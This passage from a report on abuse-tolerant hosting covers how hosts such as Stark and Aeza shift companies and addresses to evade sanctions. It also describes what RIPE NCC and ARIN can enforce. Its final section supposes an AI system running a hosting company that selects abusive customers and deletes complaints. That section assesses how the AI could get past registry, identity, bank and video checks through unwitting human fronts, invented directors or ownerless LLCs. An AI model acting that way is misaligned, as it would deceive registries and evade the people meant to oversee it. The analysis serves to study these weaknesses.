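Within the month, on 20 July, the threat-tracking company Silent Push detected address ranges moving from Aeza's AS210644 to AS211522, a new ASN run by the British company Hypercore Ltd. The new ASN falls within the range that RIPE NCC hands out, so Hypercore must have dealt with RIPE NCC either as a member or through a sponsoring LIR.

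On 19 November 2025 the US, the UK and Australia announced sanctions on another Russian host, Media Land, and the US and UK also acted against people and companies that had helped Aeza. *Willkie's United States joins Australia and the United Kingdom to sanction Media Land (2025)* summarises the joint action. SlowMist, a security company that traces cryptocurrency, lists the new Aeza targets. They include Hypercore, a front company Aeza created to move its addresses; Maksim Makarov, who had become an Aeza executive and made key decisions about evading sanctions; Ilya Zakirov, who helped to set up new companies and payment channels; and two other companies, Smart Digital Ideas in Serbia and Datavice in Uzbekistan.

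Governments took four months to list Hypercore after its first visible use. By then Aeza had other companies in other countries. The authorities could describe the network in detail, but each listing gave Aeza's remaining suppliers one more company to check without identifying the next one.

Besides freezing assets, the UK restricted internet services and trust services for Aeza Group LLC and imposed a director disqualification (BVI Financial Services Commission, 2025). Disqualification targets the use of UK companies by stopping a sanctioned party from running one. It has less effect if the host finds a director who isn't under sanctions.

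The EU had not sanctioned Aeza when VSquare, a network of investigative journalists in central Europe, reported on the company. The European Commission declined to tell the reporters whether it planned to. Aeza could therefore still do business in Europe, and a German provider, Aurologic, supplied its connectivity. RIPE NCC has to follow EU and Dutch sanctions, so American and British sanctions alone didn't oblige it to act.

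Qurium Media Foundation, a Swedish non-profit that investigates online disinformation, studied Aeza's suppliers in *Sanctioned, Still Connected*. It told VSquare that after each round of US sanctions, the infrastructure moves to new legal entities "within days". Aeza and Stark were slightly slower, with the first changes at Aeza visible within three weeks and Stark's new ASN in place after five, but both moved well before the governments acted again.

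### Older hosts and newer ones

Abuse-tolerant hosts once put more effort into owning their infrastructure. CyberBunker, the best-known example, ran its servers in a former NATO bunker in Traben-Trarbach, Germany, and held its own addresses. German police raided it and shut it down in September 2019. The bunker's thick walls could not prevent legal action, and the operators could not move the site to another country.

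Stark is not exactly the same type as either of the two Dutch-based hosts that Arnold compares. It changed companies like the newer host, but it had numbers registered to it like the older one.

| | Older Dutch host | Defunct newer host | Stark and its successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Several long-lived British, Dutch and Seychelles companies | A disposable US company with anonymous directors | A series of companies in Moldova, the UK, Russia and the Netherlands |
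| Addresses | Directly from RIPE NCC and rarely changed | Leased from several brokers | Registered, then moved between companies |
| Servers | Owned and run by its own people | Partly owned, with the data centre's staff doing much of the work | In data centres, including two in the Netherlands |
| Connection | Several large carriers, plus internet exchanges through decoy providers | The data centre's reseller service and a decoy carrier | At first mainly PQ Hosting and MIRhosting |
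| Contact with the registry | Direct and long-term | None needed for leased addresses | Needed when a new company became a member or took over an ASN |

The older Dutch host's companies have lasted for years, so investigators can build a history for each. Its addresses hardly change, which makes them easy to block. The newer host's US company was set up through a well-known registration service and was easy to abandon. Even the host's website was hard to link to the company, because the host probably advertised on underground forums and through sites that seemed to belong to somebody else.

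Dividing the business also gives its operator a way to resist being shut down. Arnold describes a host that set up American shell companies as decoy internet providers, which then bought connections from legitimate data centres. When a data centre was about to suspend the service, the decoy threatened legal action, arguing that a provider couldn't be liable for what its "customers" did. The real operator and the customer were on the same side, but the data centre had to deal with them as separate businesses.

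Police requests can go wrong in the same way. Spamhaus knows of cases in which police asked one of a host's suppliers for information and the request reached the people running the host, who could then warn customers or destroy evidence. An investigator who writes to the company listed in the registry may be writing to the suspect, or to someone the suspect pays.

Spamhaus uses the term "IP broker hopping" for a host's moves from one IPv4 broker to the next. Some brokers also help customers set up an ASN. Police and anti-abuse groups have discussed freezing or withdrawing the addresses of bad hosts, but Arnold considers this ineffective against a host that can choose from several brokers. Abuse at some brokers became so bad that Spamhaus blocked their entire allocations, including addresses that honest customers may have been using.

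When a host leases addresses, its customers have to change their settings whenever the addresses change, and a new prefix may have a bad reputation from earlier use. Arnold mentions a US host that wanted to keep its rented prefixes and bought them from the broker in August 2025. Some brokers have also tightened their checks after waves of fraudulent sign-ups. A host that wants stable addresses may therefore still have to deal with a registry.

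Spamhaus first saw the divided model in 2008, and it has since become especially common among hosts in Western countries. Arnold expects hosts that own all their infrastructure to survive mainly where police are less effective, above all in Russia. This makes sense, because owning a data centre stops being an advantage once police can get a warrant and search it.

### Less for an admission check to find

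WorkTitans was a real company with a real director. On the public evidence, it could answer RIPE NCC's questions truthfully, so it did not need false documents, which would have given RIPE NCC a reason to refuse it.

The checks also start again with each company. Stark's years of attack traffic were associated with its name and ASN, and WorkTitans had neither when it came to RIPE NCC. A registry with good records of its members could connect the two companies through contact details, payments, shared maintainers and transferred numbers. RIPE NCC is in a better position to do this than Recorded Future, because it also has documents and correspondence that outsiders can't see. But past abuse isn't a ground for refusal, so an analyst who made the connection couldn't act on it unless it also revealed false data or a breach of sanctions.

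When a host leases its addresses, there may be no application for RIPE NCC to examine. The broker has already passed the registry's checks, and it can rent the same /24 to several hosts in turn without any of them becoming members. If the broker also lets them use an ASN registered to another company, their names may never reach RIPE NCC. Anyone trying to identify them then has to rely on the broker, which collects rent for as long as they remain customers.

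Checks on new members still force some hosts to find a real company and a willing director, and they create a record that investigators can follow. Zinad's name was in the Dutch company register long before the arrests, and the RIPE Database kept the dates when the numbers moved. By September 2025, KrebsOnSecurity and Recorded Future had used these records to publish accounts of the succession. Dutch authorities took another eight months to remove the servers.

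## What a registry can do after registration

RIPE NCC and ARIN can audit a holder of internet numbers, end its contract and remove its addresses and ASN from the register. They usually remove a holder because it gave false information, broke a policy or stopped paying. Neither treats it as a breach when a host's customers spread malware or attack other networks. Removing a host from the register does not shut down its servers or end its contract with an upstream provider.

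### Monitoring and audits at RIPE NCC

RIPE NCC's outside suppliers alert it when a member's company details change. In *Registry Highlights for RIPE 90 NCC Services*, managing director Holen (2025) reported 2,389 alerts, which led to 1,430 corrections. Holen also reported that RIPE NCC couldn't match 687 members, or 3.4%, with a business register. Of these, 196 were organisations, and the rest were presumably individuals, who wouldn't normally appear in one.

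RIPE NCC also tests the e-mail addresses that holders give for abuse complaints. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, it validated about 87,000 of them that year and carried out 2,320 investigations into abuse contacts. Like ARIN's yearly e-mail to its contacts, this test shows only that the address works.

When monitoring isn't enough, RIPE NCC can audit a holder. Its audit rules (RIPE NCC, 2018), which are still in use, allow it to do so on its own initiative if it suspects inaccurate records or a breach of policy. It can also act on an outsider's complaint if the evidence is good enough. Assisted registry checks count as a milder kind of audit, and RIPE NCC completed 2,825 of them in 2025.

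During an audit, the holder must send RIPE NCC the documents it requests by a set deadline. Staff can limit the audit to the matter that prompted it or widen it. RIPE NCC doesn't tell a complainant the result unless they have a valid claim to the internet numbers involved. A security researcher who reports a host's false address may therefore hear nothing more, and has to watch the public register to see whether the address changes.

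### Grounds for ending a contract

RIPE NCC's *Closure of Members, Deregistration of Internet Resources and Legacy Internet Resources* (2026) sets out when the registry can end a membership. The table lists the main reasons.

| What the member did | When RIPE NCC can end the contract |
|---|---|
| Gave false documents or made a fraudulent request for numbers | At once |
| Refused to cooperate with an audit | At once |
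| Broke the law | At once, but only with a Dutch court order |
| Failed to supply current company papers | 30 days after the first request |
| Kept breaking policies, kept wrong records or didn't answer RIPE NCC | About three months after the first warning |
| Didn't pay | 120 days after the invoice |

When RIPE NCC revised these rules, it explained that a holder loses the numbers concerned for a single policy violation and its whole membership for repeated violations. A member that disagrees can ask for arbitration, and RIPE NCC then locks the disputed records until the arbiter rules.

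Since May 2026, RIPE NCC has sent most of its reminders by e-mail only. Fyllaridis explained in *Notification of Updates to the RIPE NCC Closure Procedure* that letters often failed to arrive and that some addresses were out of date. The change saves money, but returned letters also helped show which members' addresses were wrong. RIPE NCC still sends the final notice by both post and e-mail for most termination reasons, but only by e-mail for non-payment, by far the most common reason.

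RIPE NCC ended 187 memberships in 2025, only 3 of them for untruthful information. It closed 172 for non-payment, 9 for bankruptcy and 3 for not responding. Another 1,031 members left voluntarily. An abuse-tolerant host that pays its invoices and answers RIPE NCC's e-mails avoids the causes of nearly all of the 187 closures.

The five-year ban is the most lasting penalty for the few who are caught lying, because it still applies to them at any new company. They could still have someone else apply, and RIPE NCC would have to discover the connection.

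For anyone who wasn't a member, such as a sponsored customer, the five-year ban starts on the day they submit the false document, even if RIPE NCC discovers the forgery much later. Golestan's scheme went unnoticed at ARIN for more than four years. If a sponsored customer's forgery went unnoticed at RIPE NCC for that long, less than a year of the ban would be left. The ban also ends early if the charges are dropped, although prosecutors drop cases for reasons other than innocence, such as a lack of time or evidence.

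### What deregistration changes

Suppose RIPE NCC discovers that the example company, which holds 203.0.113.0/24 and ASN 64500 as a member, joined with a forged register extract. It e-mails the company that the contract is over and that it will deregister the numbers. A member that replies within four weeks normally gets three more months to move its customers to other addresses, and must stop announcing the old ones within that time. If the member lied, RIPE NCC can skip the three months and deregister the numbers after the four weeks.

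The process is much slower for a member that keeps breaking a policy. The member gets about 90 days of warnings before RIPE NCC ends the contract, then four weeks to respond, then the three months. If it uses all of this time, deregistration comes about seven months after the first warning.

During the process, RIPE NCC locks the company's entries so that only its own staff can change them, and adds a warning. At the end it removes the entries, and it can also delete the routing records that many upstream providers use to build their filters. A provider that rebuilds its filters automatically from the RIPE Database would then stop accepting the /24, but one that entered its filter by hand when the company first ordered the connection would keep accepting it. Any copy of the routing record in another organisation's database would also remain.

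RIPE NCC also revokes the company's digital certificate, which removes its signed route authorisation (ROA). Other networks still accept the route, because its status only changes from "valid" to "not found". The route becomes invalid only if RIPE NCC gives the /24 to another member, who signs an ROA with a different ASN. The old company would then still be using the new holder's addresses, though networks that check ROAs would drop its route.

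RIPE NCC may also withdraw reverse DNS, the lookup that turns an IP address back into a name. Many mail servers refuse messages from an address with no name, so this would quickly hinder a spammer. It would hardly affect a customer who runs a phishing site or controls hacked computers from the same address.

If the member doesn't respond, RIPE NCC may also contact the upstream provider "to investigate possible hijacking". Only this step could directly cut off the traffic, and it depends on the provider's cooperation. The stated purpose of these measures is for the deregistration to "reflect reality", so RIPE NCC may stop once the addresses are no longer announced.

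Deregistration therefore works best against a host whose upstream providers check the records. The host in the example has two providers and can stay connected if either one doesn't check. If it leases its addresses, RIPE NCC can take back its ASN but has no reason to withdraw the addresses, which are in the lessor's account. The host could then announce them under its provider's ASN or a new one.

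A sponsored customer can lose its numbers more easily. It needs a valid contract with a sponsoring LIR, and if the sponsor ends that contract, RIPE NCC can deregister the numbers. A customer that wants to object must first find another sponsor. A sponsor can end the contract on any grounds it allows, which could include abuse complaints, so a host can indirectly lose its numbers because of its behaviour. But the customer needs only one new sponsor, and there were 20,647 active LIRs at the end of 2025.

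### Reviews at ARIN

Section 12 of ARIN's policy manual lets staff review how an organisation uses its numbers when the organisation asks for more, when they suspect it obtained numbers by fraud, or when it seems not to be registering its customers properly. They can also review any organisation without a reason, unless they have completed a full review of it in the past 24 months.

If the organisation is seriously out of line with policy, ARIN asks it to return enough numbers to put this right, and can revoke them if it refuses. Staff consider how much of its space the organisation uses, and try not to take back addresses that it would soon have to request again. The manual gives the organisation at least six months to return numbers, except in cases of fraud or "violations of policy". ARIN's reviews are meant to find violations of policy, so that exception could cover most of the cases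 that matter. ARIN continues its services until the return or revocation is complete.

These rules suit a registry that wants to recover unused or wrongly obtained addresses, such as those Golestan hoarded. A usage review would find no problem with a host that rents all 256 of its addresses to phishing gangs, because every address is in use.

ARIN can also do little when it suspects something but can't prove it. In one 2025 case, it could not confirm a report, so it warned the organisation and made a note to look again if the organisation ever requested more numbers (ARIN, 2025). A host that needs only one ASN and a /24 may never request more.

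### Why abuse isn't a breach and false data is

A RIPE NCC member promises to follow the RIPE community's policies and the registry's own procedures, which cover how holders obtain numbers, use them and record who is responsible for them. RIPE NCC can compare documents to establish that a recorded company doesn't exist, in which case the register has failed in its main purpose. To establish that a host knowingly serves criminals, the registry would have to investigate the host's customers, whom it doesn't know and whose traffic it doesn't see.

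A member's contact details must allow RIPE NCC to reach the responsible party within a reasonable time, and a member counts as unresponsive if it ignores RIPE NCC's questions about its registration. These grounds don't require a member to answer anyone else, so a host can ignore every complaint from banks, police and hospitals and remain a member in good standing, provided it replies to RIPE NCC.

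In *Bulletproof servers causing mischief on the internet* (2024), a thread on RIPE's anti-abuse mailing list, Claudia Lopez of the group OSINTGuardian asked why RIPE NCC gives addresses to companies that openly advertise bulletproof hosting. Tomás Leite de Castro replied that, as far as he knew, this wasn't technically a policy violation, but giving false contact details or documents was. He thought it was better for everyone to keep these hosts' addresses in the register, where people could see who controlled them. He also thought it would do more good to ask their upstream providers to disconnect them.

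RIPE NCC's contract mentions breaking the law but leaves the decision to a Dutch court. Under its *Handling Requests for Information, Orders and Investigations from Law Enforcement Authorities* (2026), RIPE NCC likewise won't voluntarily change a registration or hand over confidential data for the police. Dutch authorities need a binding order, and authorities elsewhere in the EU can use the new eEvidence rules to obtain or preserve electronic evidence. For anything else, foreign police must go through mutual legal assistance, in which one state formally asks another to act for it.

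RIPE NCC also tells members about requests that concern them unless a law or court forbids it. This protects ordinary network operators from secret surveillance, but it would also warn a criminal host, so investigators have to make sure that their order forbids RIPE NCC from telling the member.

Police seldom ask RIPE NCC to do anything to a registration. It received 99 requests from law enforcement in 2025, and 81 of them were about who had been using a particular IP address, which it doesn't know (RIPE NCC, 2026). Eight, a record number, were binding Dutch requests for information about current or former members and one sponsored customer. RIPE NCC complied with all eight.

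From 2022 to 2025, RIPE NCC received only one request for a specific action. In 2025, a non-Dutch authority asked it to change a member's record, claiming that the member was really based in another country. RIPE NCC pointed out that it had no evidence for the claim and asked for a binding order. These figures exclude private lawsuits, but they show that the police have hardly tried the court route that RIPE NCC recommends. RIPE NCC's lack of action against criminal hosts is due partly to its own rules and partly to authorities not using their power to order it to act.

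### Sanctions freeze the record, not the network

EU sanctions are the main case in which RIPE NCC must restrict a holder without waiting for a court. Under its due diligence rules, it "may suspend" its services to a sanctioned party. In practice, according to its sanctions report for the third quarter of 2026, RIPE NCC freezes the registration of the party's numbers, so the holder can't get more numbers or transfer the ones it has (RIPE NCC, 2026). The holder keeps its membership and its entries in the register, and its network keeps running with the same numbers.

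If a holder won't cooperate with RIPE NCC's checks or can't provide the documents needed to complete them, RIPE NCC marks the case "on hold" and treats the holder as though it were under sanctions. EU law allows no grace period, so the same restrictions apply to every possible sanctions match until staff have cleared it.

As of early July 2026, RIPE NCC had frozen 25 holders and put 16 on hold, out of 2,172 alerts since it began counting. Staff had closed 2,021 alerts because the match was false, the sanctions didn't apply to RIPE NCC's services, or the party was only on the US list, and they were investigating another 110. About one alert in 87 had led to a confirmed freeze, and many legitimate operators had to wait while staff established that they only shared a name with a sanctioned person.

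RIPE NCC also checks the US sanctions list, because Dutch banks take US sanctions into account, which makes it harder to invoice listed members and receive their payments. US sanctions on a host like Aeza can therefore complicate its membership even though RIPE NCC doesn't have to enforce them.

The 41 restricted holders have about 4.8 million IPv4 addresses in total, and two Iranian members, both on hold, have 90% of them. Networks of that size normally serve many ordinary people, and deregistering the addresses would hurt those people far more than the owners. In such cases it makes sense to freeze the registration and let the network keep running.

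A freeze can stop an abuse-tolerant host from handing its numbers to a new company, which is how such hosts usually escape, but only if it comes before the transfer. By the time the EU listed Stark Industries, another company held its ASN. The 41 restricted holders are all from Iran, Russia, Belarus or Syria, whereas Stark and its main successors were based in Moldova, the UK and the Netherlands. RIPE NCC doesn't give the countries of the 110 open cases, so Stark or one of its successors could be among them. A company that has left RIPE NCC would also no longer be on the list.

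### The false documents of 2024

The best-documented enforcement case at RIPE NCC began when a member noticed unusual activity in its account. Staff then checked other accounts and found that somebody had broken into several of them and submitted forged documents to transfer the addresses to new holders. According to RIPE NCC (2024), two of these transfers went through, and one member's operations suffered.

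RIPE NCC reversed both transfers, returned the accounts to their rightful contacts and reported the forgeries to the police. It ended the membership of the party that had submitted them and banned it for five years. RIPE NCC concluded that the "timely identification of falsified documents" showed its due diligence to be "robust and effective". That is generous, since staff had accepted forged papers twice and a member's report prompted the investigation. The response was thorough, though, and shows that RIPE NCC can act decisively when somebody has lied to it.

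RIPE NCC calls such cases hijacks, which its audit rules define as any attempt to get control of numbers under false pretences. The word usually refers to a network announcing addresses that it doesn't hold, so the registry's figures are easy to misread. They count attempts to deceive the registry, and many of these are probably thefts from honest holders.

RIPE NCC carried out 219 hijack investigations in 2022, 201 in 2023 and 220 in 2025. It reviewed 12 disputed transfers in 2022 and 8 in 2023, and reported only one in 2025. By May 2024 it had made two-factor authentication compulsory for all accounts, which may explain part of the fall. In 2025 it also made 19 reports to the police, issued 13 official warnings, and ended three memberships and blocked one new application over untruthful information.

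The steady total of about 200 investigations a year could mean that the number of attempts isn't changing, or that staff only have time for that many cases. The figures don't include forgeries that nobody noticed or hosts that told the truth about themselves.

According to the annual report, RIPE NCC opened 874 new LIR accounts in 2025, while 655 applications ended in cancellation. RIPE NCC hasn't explained the cancellations. Some applicants may have been put off by the identity check, like the people who abandon ARIN's video calls. Others may have decided not to pay the €2,800 bill.

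### ARIN's fraud reports

ARIN lets anyone report suspected fraud through a form, and ARIN (2026) publishes the results every quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | Reports | Out of scope | In scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 59 | 51 | 8 |
| Second | 33 | 21 | 12 |
| Third | 39 | 31 | 8 |
| Total | 131 | 103 | 28 |

About 79% of the reports sent through ARIN's fraud form were out of scope. In the first quarter, ARIN described these as complaints about hacking, spam and phishing, and told the senders that it couldn't act. The share was similar in the third quarter of 2025, at 37 of 49.

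The 28 reports in scope related much more closely to the weaknesses that abuse-tolerant hosts exploit. Seven concerned the use of ARIN's numbers outside its region. Two concerned groups of organisations under common control that had got around the limits on the IPv4 waiting list and the reserved block for IPv6 transition. Golestan did something similar on a larger scale. Five reported suspected fraudulent organisations or registration information.

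ARIN was still investigating 18 of the 28 cases when it published the results. In four others, it found that the contact details somebody had complained about worked, and in one it explained a number's history. The remaining five involved networks announcing addresses without authority, and in all five the announcements ended. That is encouraging, because a registry has no technical means of stopping a route. But it may only show that people withdraw a route when it was a mistake or when their provider gets a call. A host that had lost its numbers for fraud would have more reason to resist.

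None of the 28 had led to a reported revocation. ARIN doesn't update these pages, so they can't show how the open cases ended. They also leave out cases that ARIN found itself, such as those that begin with Radcliffe's team. The small number of reports in scope might mean that fraud against ARIN is rare, or that outsiders can't recognise it. A shell company that has given its correct legal name and address looks much like any other small company in the register.

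### Neutrality and its critics

RIPE NCC says in its due diligence rules that it believes "the means of communication should not be affected by political discussions or disputes". It wants to keep the register accurate and leave judgements about conduct to courts and governments. Some of its members come from countries at war with one another, and each side could describe the other's networks as criminal. If RIPE NCC decided for itself who was too harmful to hold addresses, it would soon receive demands from every side.

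The broadcaster beIN, which owns sports rights and has long pursued pirate streams, criticized this position in a 2025 submission to the US Trade Representative. It complained of "poor governance and a non-existent know your customer" check at RIPE NCC. It argued that hosts give false or incomplete contact details, which makes it impossible to serve them with takedown notices. Andrew (2025), a trustee of the Internet Watch Foundation, which works against child abuse images, replied on a RIPE mailing list that better checks would make things harder for criminals.

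Some of what beIN described is already a serious breach. If a host gives a false business address, RIPE NCC can end its contract at once, regardless of whether the host streams football or sells malware. Enforcing this rule is compatible with neutrality because it applies to every member in the same way. The criticism is then that RIPE NCC enforces it too little. Three terminations in a year among some 20,000 members does seem very few, but the number would also be low if most hosts had learned that correct papers serve them better. RIPE NCC could help settle the question by auditing a random sample of members and publishing how many had given false information.

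Other items on beIN's list are within the rules. An address shared with many other companies can be a company's real registered address, as Stark's mail drop in London was. An unmonitored mailbox can pass validation. RIPE NCC verifies that every member exists and who signs for it, so calling the check "non-existent" is wrong. It would be fairer to complain that a host can satisfy RIPE NCC and still be impossible for anyone else to reach.

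In the same discussion Alex de Joode, who had brought beIN's complaint to the list, pointed to hosts that rent ASNs and address blocks while the registered name stays the same. The closure rules require holders to register their assignments properly, and repeated failure is a ground for termination. But if the register names the broker and the broker answers RIPE NCC's e-mails, RIPE NCC can reach a responsible party, and it isn't obvious that anyone has broken the rule on contact data.

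People who run networks also disagree about how bad the data is. In the 2024 thread, Suresh Ramasubramanian compared RIPE NCC to a bank manager who lends money on any random paperwork. Gert Doering replied that the claim had "as usual, no basis" and that repeating it only annoyed people. Carlos Friaças recalled finding members from outside the region with nonsensical details in 2018, and Doering agreed that RIPE NCC should fix such cases. Holen's later figures favour Doering on members, since only about 1% of them were organisations that RIPE NCC couldn't match with a business register. The figures don't cover the tenants of leased addresses, who were a large part of beIN's and de Joode's complaints.

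Recorded Future judged the sanctions on Stark largely ineffective, and its complaint about the lack of "meaningful intervention by RIPE NCC" is harder to dismiss. Stark's past attacks did not give RIPE NCC grounds to refuse WorkTitans, but it could have opened an audit if it suspected that the company's information was false. It could also have treated WorkTitans as a possible sanctions match and asked for documents about the connection with PQ Hosting. If WorkTitans hadn't produced them, RIPE NCC's practice would have been to put the company on hold.

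The rules left RIPE NCC more room to act than its neutrality suggests, although outsiders can't see whether it used that room. A hold would have stopped WorkTitans from later transferring its number resources to another company and, if placed before 24 June 2025, from getting its own ASN. It would not have disconnected any servers, and the host could have kept using its existing addresses through MIRhosting until the police came.

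## How an AI-directed entity would fare against each check

Suppose an AI system makes the decisions at the company that holds 203.0.113.0/24 and ASN 64500. It chooses the customers, writes the e-mails and decides which complaints to delete. RIPE NCC's admission rules don't mention AI, so the company would face the same checks as WorkTitans did. Whether it passed would depend mostly on which human, if any, dealt with the registry on its behalf.

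A human partner might own the company and sign its documents, knowing that an AI system runs it. A hired representative might do the same job believing that the instructions come from a human employer. The director might be an invented person, like the officers of Golestan's companies. Or the company's founding documents might put software in control instead of a human.

The table gives the likely result at each check, roughly in the order a new operator meets them.

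| Check | Partner who knows | Hired representative who doesn't | Invented person | No human in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal person | Passes | Passes | Passes where the state doesn't check directors | Passes if a state recognises the company |
| Authorised human | Passes | Passes | Fails if the registry looks for proof | Fails, unless it appoints somebody |
| Identity document | Passes | Passes | Should fail, if the registry asks for one | Has none to show |
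| Video call | Passes | Passes on identity, may struggle with questions | Should fail, if ARIN asks for a call | Has nobody to send |
| Payment | Passes | Passes | Has to satisfy a bank first | Has to satisfy a bank first |
| Upstream contract | Passes | Passes | Depends on the provider | Depends on the provider |

### Forming the company

RIPE NCC registers numbers only to people and to organisations with legal personality, and ARIN only to legally formed businesses. An AI system is none of these, so it has to work through a company or, at RIPE NCC, through a person who applies as an individual.

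AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can already do much of the work of forming a company. On 1 May 2026 the firm ClawBank announced that its agent Manfred had done so. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), the agent applied for a federal tax number on the US tax agency's website and received it within seconds. It then opened an insured bank account for its limited liability company (LLC) and set up a cryptocurrency wallet.

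ClawBank built Manfred to trade cryptocurrency, though it couldn't do so at the time. Conder, speaking for the company, said Manfred was "to the company's knowledge" the first agent to form its own corporation (TradeBytes, 2026). That is a developer's claim about its own product, but the individual steps aren't implausible, since people form companies through online forms every day.

Within four weeks, Meow was selling the same thing. Its *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (2026) advertises a service in which an agent forms an LLC, a corporation or a partnership in any US state and opens a business account in a single conversation. In *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC*, Crawford (2026) writes for Meow that forming a company this way takes about 15 minutes and that every AI agent in commercial use should have one. But Crawford describes the agent as one that "walks the operator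 through" the steps. A human customer is therefore still involved, which this report counts as a partner who knows, and the forms presumably carry that customer's details.

A company formed this way would meet ARIN's requirement as well as any other, provided it was active and its papers were in order. The check on legal existence would therefore stop a program that had no company, but little else. Even a company with an invented director can be registered where the state doesn't verify directors. Golestan's Channel Partners were legally registered although their officers didn't exist. Where a state does verify directors, the scheme fails before it reaches an Internet registry.

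### Someone with authority to sign

A partner who owns the company, or a hired representative the company has properly appointed, can truthfully give RIPE NCC a name and position. Neither has to explain where their instructions come from.

The closest evidence on whether an AI system could find such a representative comes from Andon Labs, a company that lets AI agents run real businesses as an experiment. An agent called Luna manages its San Francisco store. Particle.news' *AI Agent Runs San Francisco Store as Autonomous Boss* reports that Luna advertised on the big job sites, interviewed candidates by phone and hired two full-time workers. It admitted to being an AI when candidates asked, but didn't always mention this at the start of a call. Fortune (2026) describes another agent that recruited a barista for an Andon Labs café in much the same way.

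So an agent can recruit people, some of whom may not realise at first what they are talking to. But humans supplied nearly all of what the store legally needed. Fortune reports that Andon Labs formally employs the workers. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* adds that the lab signed the three-year lease and provided $100,000 and a corporate card. When Luna recommended dismissing someone, people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

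Company directors also take on more legal responsibility than shop assistants. They sign contracts and can end up in court, so a sensible candidate would want to know who owns the business. But some people lend their names to companies for money and ask few questions, so needing a director would slow an AI system down rather than stop it.

The bigger problem for the AI system might come later, because relying on an unwitting director requires a great deal of trust. If the representative is the only director, the representative legally runs the company. RIPE NCC's rules let a contact person with delegated access to the member portal request changes to the registration, which an AI system could do with the right login. However, transferring numbers to somebody else requires the signature of a person with general authority to act for the company. The representative could sell the /24 for about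 $6,200 and keep the money, and the registry would have no reason to object.

An invented director is riskier at this stage, because a false name gives RIPE NCC grounds to end the contract immediately. The five-year ban that follows is less effective than it would be against a human fraudster, because it applies to people. If everyone named on the application is imaginary, RIPE NCC can ban the names but would still have to find out who or what was behind them.

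The same applies to prosecution. John Curran told ARIN's April 2026 meeting that some people had plainly made false statements to misuse its addresses, which is a crime in the US, and that ARIN was not aggressively pursuing these cases. He asked members whether it should, since doing so might deter others. Prosecution could deter a human partner or a paid front man, who can go to prison. It would deter an AI system with no human accomplice only if the system gave some weight to the consequences for whoever built it.

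### Documents and the video call

A human partner or a hired representative can honestly pass iDenfy's check with their own passport. An invented person should fail, though criminals have used deepfakes for identity theft, according to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

ARIN's staff have the same worry about their video calls. AI "is presenting an issue", Radcliffe told the April 2026 meeting. The integrity team holds a Zoom call with every customer it handles to verify that they are real people, and staff sometimes ask customers to take off their glasses. The general counsel, Michael Abejuela, also mentioned AI when describing how people keep finding new ways to defraud ARIN.

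These remarks concern applicants who aren't real. The call is well suited to catching them, or at least to making them give up, but it only covers the roughly 15% of requests that staff pass to the team. An employee who takes instructions from an AI system would appear on the call as a real person. Staff might still notice something odd when they ask about the business, since someone who has only lent their name may give vague answers. But a competent network engineer who believes they work for a normal hosting company can explain the routers, the two providers and the customers, and would be hard to detect in conversation because they are sincere.

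ARIN can also ask for a call after registration. Staff often use video calls to review how a holder uses its numbers, and Radcliffe called this power one of the strongest the team has. Most of these calls are friendly, since many holders didn't know they were breaking a rule. But a company with an invented director would need someone to appear for each review.

The team may run short of staff time before its methods fail. At the same meeting, Kevin Blumberg, a network operator, said that much of this work "isn't scalable" and that members pay for it. ARIN sends about 35 requests a month to a team that had three people in 2025. AI agents can fill in forms far faster than humans can hold conversations, so even clumsy automated applications could take up a lot of staff time. John Sweeting replied that ARIN was looking for tools to automate some of the work and wouldn't rule out AI.

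### Paying the bill

The costs are small, starting at $325 for the first year at ARIN and about €200 through a RIPE NCC sponsor. An AI-run business could afford them even if it performed poorly. Particle.news reported early sales of about $2,000 at Luna's shop, against some $15,000 spent on stock.

Paying normally requires a bank account or a card, and banks ask for more information about their customers than registries do. In the EU, this includes who the beneficial owner is. Manfred's bank needed the customer identification that US law requires, and BlockEden.xyz reports that the agent provided it. An agent has no identity papers, so the details must have belonged to somebody, most likely a person connected with ClawBank.

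An AI system with a human partner or a hired representative can use an account opened by that person. An invented director would have to get past the bank as well as the registry, and the bank is better equipped. The bank's check is perhaps the most useful in the table for finding out who is behind a company, but the registries get little benefit from it because they see only the payment, while the bank keeps what it knows about the customer.

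Software can hold cryptocurrency without a bank, which is why the legal debate about companies run by software began with Bitcoin. The registries set their fees in euros and dollars, so a system with only cryptocurrency would still need a person or business with an ordinary account to pay them.

### The upstream provider

A company with internet numbers still needs a provider to carry its traffic, and providers differ too much to say in general how an AI-directed company would fare. A careful provider would phone the registered contact, ask what the company does and perhaps ask to meet someone. The multinational in the Indonesian case connected an impostor without confirming who had placed the order. An AI system that controls a properly registered company would be in a stronger position than that impostor, because its order would match the registry's records and it would control the phone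 number listed there.

The hired representative is needed here mainly for in-person tasks, such as signing for a rack, letting an engineer in and replacing a broken disk. Data centres sell much of this work as a service, and the company can avoid it by renting virtual servers.

Unlike the registry, the provider can disconnect the customer at any time. If the company answers complaints but keeps sending attack traffic, the provider has enough reason to cut it off without establishing that an AI system is in charge. Disconnection works equally well against all four arrangements, provided both upstream providers are willing to do it.

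### The company without members

The arrangement with no human in control is possible only if the law allows such a company. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, law professor Bayern (2014) argues from the details of a statute that some US states may already allow one.

An LLC normally has members, who own it. Under the uniform law that several states have adopted, an LLC can briefly have none, for example when the last parent in a family company dies and the children have 30 days to decide who will take over. Under that law, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members.

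The same law lists the rules that an LLC's operating agreement, the private contract that governs the company, cannot change, and the 90-day rule isn't among them. Bayern concludes that a founder can write an agreement that sets the rule aside and leaves the company's decisions to software, and can then withdraw. This leaves a legal person without an owner that can sign contracts, hold property, sue and, at least in principle, open a bank account. US courts usually apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs, so only one state would need to allow this.

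In the 1980s the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a corporation that bought back all its own shares and so belonged to nobody. *In the Company of Robots* (Bayern, 2021) describes a simpler technique that needs no shares and lets "any existing natural or legal person" create an ownerless organisation. An AI system therefore couldn't create the company by itself, though it could perhaps use another company it already controlled.

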